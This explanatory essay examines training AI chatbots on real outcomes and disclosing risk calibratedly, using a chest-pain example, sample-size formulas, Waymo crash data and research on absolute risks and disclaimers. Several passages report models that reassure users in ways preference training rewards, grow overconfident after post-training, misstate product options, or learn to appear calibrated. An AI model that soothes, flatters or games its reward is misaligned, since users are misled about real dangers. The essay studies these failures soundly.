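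The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten chatbot replies, so its 200 participants provide less evidence than 200 separate conversations would. Participants also didn't spend their own money. To check the simulated judge, the researchers had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. That result is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

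None of the tasks involved physical danger. Like the man with the tight chest, the shoppers couldn't check the fact that mattered most. But they weren't frightened, and fear might make people either more eager for comfort or more willing to accept a warning.

### When hindsight favors the soothing answer

Hindsight feedback corrected the shopping chatbot because bad advice usually led to a visibly bad purchase. The same procedure could make matters worse when the danger is rare.

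Suppose a rater sees one simulated outcome for each answer to the man with the tight chest. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the soothing answer leads to a quiet night and the urgent one to an unnecessary hospital visit, so the rater prefers the soothing answer. In the other comparison, the soothing answer leads to an untreated heart attack, so the rater prefers the urgent one. The soothing answer is therefore preferred 95% of the time, and the formula that turns choices into rewards gives it a lead of 2.94, up from 0.847 when 70% of raters preferred it without hindsight. Yet the urgent answer has the better average outcome, −2 compared with −5.

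Raters' choices record which outcome was better but not by how much, so a heart attack counts no more than a wasted evening. Developers could avoid this by showing them the results for a thousand simulated men at once, or by using the average outcome as the reward. Either way, the world model would have to simulate heart attacks at the right rate among men with chest tightness, and it would probably learn that rate from the same medical literature a cardiologist uses.

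Another weakness of partial hindsight is that someone who learns only the result of their own choice can't tell what the alternative would have brought. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, found that it had the right racks, and had no reason to complain. Likewise, a man who goes to hospital and turns out to have a pulled muscle never learns what would have happened if it had been a heart attack and he had stayed home.

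### How many conversations a comparison needs

Real outcomes would avoid errors in the world model, but serious harms are so rare that a company needs a great many conversations to measure them. Suppose one version of a chatbot leads to serious harm in 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and a new version halves this to 2.5. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed with each version is

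*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of harm, 0.0005 and 0.00025. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 94,000 conversations with each version.

The old version would lead to about 47 harms in those conversations and the new one to about 23. Nearly all the information comes from these few cases. If both rates were ten times lower, the company would need about ten times as many conversations. If the new version reduced harm by only a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 per 10,000, the company would need about 3 million conversations with each version.

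Finding no harm in a sample of conversations only limits how high the true rate of harm could be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so that is the upper limit of the rate with 95% confidence. After 10,000 conversations without a death, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million such conversations.

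### Finding out what happened

A large company could collect that many conversations, but it would also have to find out what happened after each one. A heart attack may show up within hours, while cancer from radon can take decades, by which time the company will have replaced the model many times. Liang and colleagues prove that the further ahead raters see, the smaller the error from ignoring what happens after that. But their proof gives later outcomes less weight. If each year counts for 10% less than the one before, a cancer 20 years away counts for only 12% as much as one today.

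People also drop out of contact. If one user in five answers a message asking how they are, the company must contact 470,000 users of each version to hear from 94,000. People who died can't reply, so the missing answers are not random, and the company could wrongly conclude that nobody had died.

Another difficulty is that different people get different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives the urgent answer mostly to users whose messages suggest high risk, and that the urgent answer halves the risk of death for everybody. These invented figures show what the company would see:

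| Answer | Deaths, high-risk users | Deaths, low-risk users | Deaths, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 181 of 10,000 (1.8%) |
| Soothing | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 58 of 10,000 (0.6%) |

The urgent answer looks three times as deadly because sicker people received it. A model trained on the last column would learn to reassure people. The company could correct for differences it knows about, but a short message often leaves out a person's age, medical history and distance from a hospital.

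Choosing answers at random would solve this problem, but no doctor would agree to an experiment that told some men with possible heart attacks to go to bed. It would be more acceptable for companies to randomize between answers that experts consider equally safe, such as two ways of telling someone to call an ambulance.

Linking conversations to medical records or death registers also raises privacy concerns. People who knew that a company would look up their records might not mention suicidal thoughts or drug use. To protect privacy, a hospital system could report only the total number of deaths for each version of the chatbot. The developer could then compare two versions but could not tell which answers did harm.

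Measuring an earlier outcome instead can reduce the delay and the number of conversations needed. A company might check whether users with chest pain sought care within a day, since that is common and easy to ask about. But a model rewarded for this would score best by telling everyone with chest pain to go to hospital, including the woman with a two-second stab under one rib. A better measure would count both the people with heart attacks who reached hospital in time and the people who went needlessly, but the company would then need to know each person's diagnosis.

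### Forecasting models trained on real events

Several groups have trained language models on real outcomes by having them forecast events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model only information from before each event and rewarded its forecasts according to what happened. The reward depends on the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so the model does best by reporting its honest estimate. Training improved the forecasts of Qwen3-32B, an open model, by 27% on a standard score and halved the error in its stated probabilities. The trained model forecast better than a related model seven times its size.

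Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let a model search for its own evidence while it trained on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model's stated probabilities became 30% to 40% more accurate, and its average number of search attempts per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

Most of this work uses past events, so the answers are available at once. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses events that haven't happened yet. Its software stores each forecast and the steps that led to it, fills in the reward when the outcome becomes known, and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds of this training. Developers could store medical advice the same way while they wait to learn the outcome.

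Outcome training can make a model overconfident about uncertain events, which matters for rare dangers. *AlphaBet* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Bereket and Leskovec that this can happen with GRPO, a popular training method. GRPO compares several forecasts of the same event and divides the differences in their scores by how spread out the scores are.

Suppose a model gives each of 20 men a 5% chance of a heart attack, and one of them has one. Under a squared-error score, that one case pushes the forecast up 19 times as hard as each uneventful case pushes it down, so the pushes cancel out and the forecast stays at the correct 5%. Dividing by the spread makes every push about equally strong. The 19 pushes down then outweigh the one push up, and the forecast drifts toward zero. Afifi and colleagues used GRPO and still got more accurate probabilities, so this drift isn't inevitable.

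Forecasting also avoids most of the problems of learning from the outcomes of advice. The outcome of a public event is the same for everyone and usually doesn't depend on the forecast. But if a chatbot tells the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance, and he does, its advice has changed the outcome. These studies are good evidence that models can learn accurate probabilities from real events, but they don't show that models can use outcomes to learn which advice keeps people safe.

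### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case in which companies and regulators count the harm from an AI system on a large scale. Federal rules require companies to report crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also voluntarily publishes its mileage. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

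*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The first row of the table shows this study's rates as given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The other rows are Waymo's own figures through June 2026. All the figures count vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

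| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. Together with the 95% reduction, this implies about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. A count of three can vary a lot by chance, but even so, the reduction would be between about 85% and 99%. The injury figure has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction after 7.1 million miles.

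Deaths are still too rare to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate of fatal crashes in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have three or four over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been in none, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely different from the human rate. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Injuries and airbag deployments therefore serve as stand-ins. They are more convincing than hospital visits would be for a chatbot, because a car can't improve them just by being alarmist.

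### Disputes over whom to compare

The human figures depend on which drivers and crashes researchers include. People fail to report about half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless car companies report far more, including scraped undercarriages. Teoh and colleagues therefore had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept only 22% of the 736 crashes in which the automation was in use on a public road. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes they kept. Matching the human rate would have taken about 200, so the result would reverse only if the researchers had misjudged a great many crashes.

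Waymo makes the opposite adjustment for injury crashes, raising the human rate because it assumes 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

The choice of place matters more. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and years, but Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive, and busy areas have more crashes. The human rate it uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix, while its cars have similar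 rates in both cities. Much of the apparent advantage in San Francisco therefore depends on whether that adjustment is right.

Gizmodo pointed out that much of the evidence came from Waymo itself and that its cars had done almost all their driving off freeways. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures as well, which makes the comparison fairer but means it doesn't cover freeway driving. None of the cities gets much snow either. In January, Zipper (2026) concluded in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody knew the answer. The IIHS study in July weakened the objection that only Waymo had found a safety advantage.

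The average driver may also be the wrong comparison, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study compared Waymo's cars with all human-driven cars and with newer ones only. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for the newer ones, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the difference. Waymo has no comparable figure for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

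A comparison with professional drivers shows how unreliable such figures can be. In July 2026, a research program at Hunter College reported that Waymo's cars had more fatal and injury crashes per mile than New York City's taxis and other for-hire cars. Nessen (2026) covered the report for the news site Gothamist, which later added a note that the researchers had retracted their analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. According to Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, a third of the statistical case came from one crash in San Francisco. A Tesla traveling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, killing a person in one of them, and that car bumped an empty Waymo. Counting crashes regardless of fault avoids arguments about blame, but when there are few crashes, a single one can decide the result.

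### Fear of driverless cars

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable. Even as the cars became more common, the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of driverless taxis over those years.

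This fits what the hazard surveys found about dread and control, since a passenger in a driverless car can't do much to prevent a crash. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*, and three in four wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want this, but 72% of them were comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Riding may reduce fear, or people who weren't afraid may have been more willing to ride.

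Being uncomfortable with driverless cars is also different from misjudging how dangerous they are. The surveys didn't ask people how often they thought the cars crash. Some people may be uncomfortable because they live where it snows and have little evidence about how safe a driverless car would be there. Others may object to companies testing new technology on public streets.

If raters shared the public's discomfort with driverless taxis, preference training could teach a chatbot to recommend driving home instead of taking one. Crash data could correct this. At the rates in the table, a Waymo has about a 3 in a million chance of being in an injury crash over five miles, compared with 19 in a million for the average human driver. That average may be too high for someone who is sober and careful, and is probably much too low for someone who has been drinking. A model rewarded only for matching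 the average would give both people the same advice.

### Unseen catastrophes and the weight of different harms

Outcome data can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Suppose a technology has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year, but five years of records have a 99.5% chance of showing no deaths. A model trained on those records would learn that the technology is harmless.

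The 3/*n* rule works only if cases are independent, so it offers little protection here. Waymo's cars run similar software, so a faulty update or an unfamiliar situation could make many of them fail on the same day, however many miles they had driven safely before. A chatbot could give millions of people the same bad advice at the start of an epidemic. Developers need engineering analysis, deliberate tests of rare situations and expert judgment to estimate such risks. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough even to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

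Outcome data also can't determine how much each kind of harm should count. In the example of the 1,000 messages about a tight chest, the urgent answer causes 190 unnecessary hospital trips for each death it prevents. A developer could measure that number precisely from records, but would still have to decide whether preventing a death is worth that many trips, or whether it would be worth 100,000.

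Liang and colleagues had to make this kind of choice even for televisions. They decided that buying the wrong one was exactly as bad as buying the best one was good. Crash data leave similar questions open. Waymo says its comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers is still too low a standard. A developer who turns outcomes into a single reward must also decide whether an injured pedestrian counts the same as an injured passenger, who chose to get into the car.

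## Telling users the size and uncertainty of a risk

Expert ratings and outcome data can improve a model's estimate of a danger, but users benefit only if the answer conveys that estimate in a way they understand. Calibrated disclosure means stating the size and uncertainty of a risk, using probabilities that match observed frequencies. The man with the tight chest could then judge his danger from a figure instead of from the tone of the answer.

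### Checking calibration

When a calibrated model states a 5% risk, the harm occurs in about 5% of cases. To check calibration, a developer groups the model's statements by probability and counts how often the harm occurred in each group. If the model told 1,000 people there was a 5% chance they were having a heart attack, about 50 of them should have been having one, though chance would usually put the number anywhere between 36 and 64. With only 100 people, the usual range would be one to nine.

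Expected calibration error is a common summary of how closely stated risks match observed rates. It is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a model tells 800 people their risk is 1% and 200 people their risk is 20%, and the observed rates are 3% and 15%. The error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.026, which looks small even though the model told 800 people that their risk was a third of its true size.

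Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful advice. If a model told everyone who mentioned chest pain that there was a 5% chance they were having a heart attack, and 5% of them were, it would be perfectly calibrated. But it would give the same figure to a man with a tight chest and a woman with a two-second stab of pain under one rib, even though their risks differ.

### "Doubles the risk"

A relative risk compares two probabilities without giving either. A drug that raises the risk of a blood clot from 1 to 2 in 10,000 doubles the risk and causes one extra clot for every 10,000 people who take it. A drug that raises the risk from 1,000 to 2,000 in 10,000 also doubles it, but causes 1,000 extra clots among the same number of people. Absolute risks, such as "2 in 10,000", show which case applies.

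In March 2019 the BBC News website showed each reader one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version reported that eating more mushrooms lowered the chances of impairment by 50%. The other gave the rates, 19 in 100 for people who ate few mushrooms and 9 in 100 for people who ate more. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, analyzed survey answers from 1,093 readers.

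Some participants who had seen only the 50% were asked to guess the two rates. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 per 100, were nearly right, but individual guesses varied widely, with a median error of 11 per 100 for the higher rate and 6 for the lower one. Readers who had seen the rates and were asked to recall them had a median error of zero, and they found the story just as interesting and easy to understand. About 80% of the participants had a degree, so readers in general might guess less well.

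Relative figures also persuade people more than absolute ones. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which 57% of patients chose a hypothetical medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, and 15% when they read it in absolute terms. Cochrane's review of 35 studies, *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, found the same tendency in doctors and patients, although people understood both formats about equally well. None of the comparisons measured what people went on to do.

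Alarm about a risk can change many people's behavior. In 1995, news of research linking the contraceptive pill to blood clots led more women to stop taking it. According to *YouTube and the implementation and discontinuation of the oral contraceptive pill*, unintended pregnancies and abortions then increased in countries including New Zealand, Britain and Norway.

### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies count people at each step instead of combining percentages. Suppose 5% of people with a symptom are having a heart attack, and a test is positive for 90% of those who are and 10% of those who aren't. Few people can work out from these percentages what a positive result means. In natural frequencies, 50 of 1,000 people are having a heart attack, and 45 of them test positive. So do 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 people with a positive test, 45 are having a heart attack, or about 32%. (The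 test is invented.)

*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Many of those who failed had converted the frequencies back into probabilities. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students gave 45% correct answers with natural frequencies and 7% with probabilities. Natural frequencies therefore help a great deal, but most people still get the wrong answer, so a chatbot should do the arithmetic and state the result.

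### Ranges and words

A model that is unsure of a risk can give a range or put its uncertainty into words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in an experiment with 1,122 people. Participants read a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

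Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. The small drop for the range could easily be due to chance. However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range.

Readers may also miss what a range means. In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range's width without clearly changing how uncertain people thought the number was. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. At most 4% of readers in any group shown no margin of error understood how imprecise the result was, compared with 21%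 to 36% of those shown one.

People also disagree about what words such as "unlikely" mean. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten trials and found that common verbal labels led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. Chatbots could cause the opposite error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities to both "unlikely" and "likely" than people do. If a model calls a heart attack unlikely, the reader may imagine a smaller risk than the model estimated.

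Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models choose a phrase, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", for simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but they did not reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and they were even worse at describing uncertainty. Most of the nine were small, though the test included GPT-5.4. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, and both conditions would apply to a frightened man with a tight chest.

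### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is −ln(*p*) if the harm occurs and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Both rules are "proper", meaning that stating the true rate gives the lowest expected penalty.

When the true rate is 5%, stating 5% gives an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475. The table compares this score with the result of understating the risk.

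| Stated risk | Brier score | Log loss | Plain gap between *p* and *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 | 0.059 |
| 0% | 0.0500 | infinite | 0.050 |

The rule in the last column isn't proper. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty of this form for a model's confidence in its own answers. Using it for rare harms would be a mistake, because the model would minimize its penalty by reporting every small risk as zero. The paper also notes that such a penalty requires the true answer, which developers usually lack for open-ended advice.

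Even proper scoring rules only slightly penalize a reassuringly low figure. If the true risk is 5%, saying 1% instead raises the expected penalty by only 0.0016 under the Brier score and 0.041 under log loss. Suppose a developer adds the score, at equal weight, to a reward learned from raters, and 51% of raters prefer the answer that says 1%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that answer's learned reward is 0.040 higher, which is 25 times the Brier penalty and almost equal to the log loss penalty. If 52% prefer it, the difference is 0.080, which is larger than either penalty.

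The imbalance is worse for rarer harms. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and the model's estimate is 1 in 10,000, the error adds less than 0.000001 to the expected Brier score and about 0.0014 to the expected log loss.

These tiny differences can change what a person does. With the earlier weights for an untreated heart attack and a hospital visit, going to hospital is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2%, so the man would stay at home if he believed the risk was 1%. A developer could give the score far more weight, or could reject answers whose stated risk is too far from the best estimate and have raters compare only the rest.

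Scoring rules work when no other reward competes with them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems. Rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated confidence, while rewarding only correct answers tended to make the models overconfident. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues from theory that adding a calibration term to a reward learned from raters gives a model an incentive to appear calibrated rather than be calibrated. It also argues that a strong enough penalty (a high β) for moving away from a well-calibrated starting model would limit the damage.

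### Why confident answers win

Raters and reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, as the HH-RLHF data and the tests by Fein's team showed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models favored confident answers whether or not they were correct.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also damages calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. Before, 3% to 4% of the answers a model gave with at least 95% confidence were wrong, which is within the 5% that good calibration allows. Afterwards, 11% to 26% were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the number of these confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768.

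Post-training uses example answers as well as preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' effect. Huang and colleagues tracked one model through these stages. Training on examples narrowed the range of its likely answers, and preference training then increased the chosen answer's lead in probability over the alternatives, even when that answer was wrong. A modified form of preference training that limits this lead reduced confident errors by up to 35%. All five models were small by current standards, and "confidence" here means the probability a model assigns to its own words, which users never see.

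Benchmarks add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing.

Users are poorly placed to correct for a model's overconfidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that speakers of several languages rely too much on overconfident models. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a weak check, because models are especially confident when they assess their own answers.

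Hedging can help if the hedges are on the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to only the AI's wrong answers. Users' acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, only 69% of them were on wrong answers, and acceptance of the correct answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. These groups of answers were small, and the overall effects of the model's own hedging weren't statistically significant. A misplaced hedge could still be dangerous if it makes a user doubt correct advice to call an ambulance.

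### How often models give medical disclaimers

A medical disclaimer tells the user that the model isn't a doctor or isn't qualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but 4.8% of answers about emergencies.

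A newer count, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), found more disclaimers. They appeared in 11% of 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Twenty-one of the models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%. When the message came from a patient, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models gave them at most 1% of the time.

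The two studies used different questions, so their counts can't show that disclaimers are returning. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 81% of its answers to the mental health questions in the first study, but in 12% of its answers to patients in the second.

Answers can have fewer disclaimers without giving less safety information. Flathers and colleagues found that 85% of the answers advised seeing a professional, and 95% did when a patient or caregiver was asking. A disclaimer can also replace useful advice. In the case Guo and colleagues report, doctors had repeatedly found a user's chest pain harmless. When the user asked Gemini for help, it answered that it was not a medical professional and that the user should see one if worried, which ignored what the doctors had already said.

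### What disclosure does to trust and behavior

Telling people about AI's weaknesses makes them trust it less, but doesn't seem to help them decide when to use it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models, with examples. They all then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

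Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones. But participants' confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

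Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, not what people did with real advice. The cards described the chatbot's failings rather than the size of any particular danger, so we can learn little from the result about figures such as "5 in 100".

Lower trust might still matter if people rely on trust to judge danger. In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk in a hazard, but only when they felt they knew little about it. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, up from 90 people and 25 hazards.

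They found the reverse. One standard deviation more trust went with 0.15 standard deviations less perceived risk among people who felt they knew little, and 0.18 less among those who felt well informed. The gap is small, so the safer conclusion is that trust goes with lower perceived risk at every level of knowledge. In an unplanned analysis, the link was slightly stronger among people who felt they lacked control over a hazard. If that holds for chatbots, a man who can do nothing about his own heart attack may rely more on an adviser he trusts. However, the study concerned authorities, and its findings are correlational.

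Changing trust may not change behavior. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* pooled experiments with 3,761 people. The experiments raised trust in science, but people's intentions to wear masks, keep their distance or get vaccinated stayed the same.

### When disclosure fails

A warning that appears under every answer can't help anyone tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one, and people have little reason to keep reading it. It is unclear whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. Zhou's experiment didn't test this, since every group saw the line, including the comparison group.

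A precise number can also have little evidence behind it. A chatbot that told the man "your risk is 5.1%" would be applying the emergency department figure to someone at home whom nobody had examined. Fischhoff, in *Risk*, gives an older example from engineering, where analysts sometimes calculate how risky a plant is from a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to occur for an accident. The resulting numbers are usually quite imprecise, and he adds that experts often fail to remind people of the limits of their methods. People's own estimates can change a hundredfold with the format of the question, so they are unlikely to notice when a chatbot's figure is unfounded.

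Even an accurate figure may not change how dangerous something feels. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people read how often a medicine causes side effects and then rated their own risk as higher than the stated figure. Part of this gap was an artifact of the rating scale, which accepted only whole percentages even though two of the stated risks were 0.1% and 0.01%. People can also underrate a risk. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that patients often regard a 20% risk of a fracture as low or intermediate, while doctors consider it high.

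Fischhoff observes that few controversies over risk are only about its size. The woman who lives near the planned waste store could believe the figure she was given and still object to the plan.

### An answer for the man with the tight chest

An answer that gives the next step, the size of the risk and its uncertainty might read:

> Call an ambulance now, before you read the rest of this. Of every 100 people who go to hospital with chest pain, about 5 are having a heart attack or are close to one. That is high enough to need checking tonight. Your own risk could be higher or lower, because the figure comes from hospital patients and nobody has examined you. The cause may well be stress, but you can't tell from how it feels. Sit down while you wait.

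The instruction comes first because a frightened reader may stop after one sentence. The answer gives the absolute risk as a count of people and explains why the figure is uncertain. It also says the risk is high enough to act on, since the reader might otherwise take "5 in 100" as good news. It includes the one comforting fact that the evidence supports, which may lead raters to score it higher.

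The figure could still do harm by persuading some people to stay at home. A company could test this by randomly leaving out the figure and its explanation for some users, then asking all users the next day whether they had called. Both versions would keep the instruction to call, so nobody would get unsafe advice. If 80% called after one version and 85% after the other, about 900 replies for each version would usually be enough to detect the difference.
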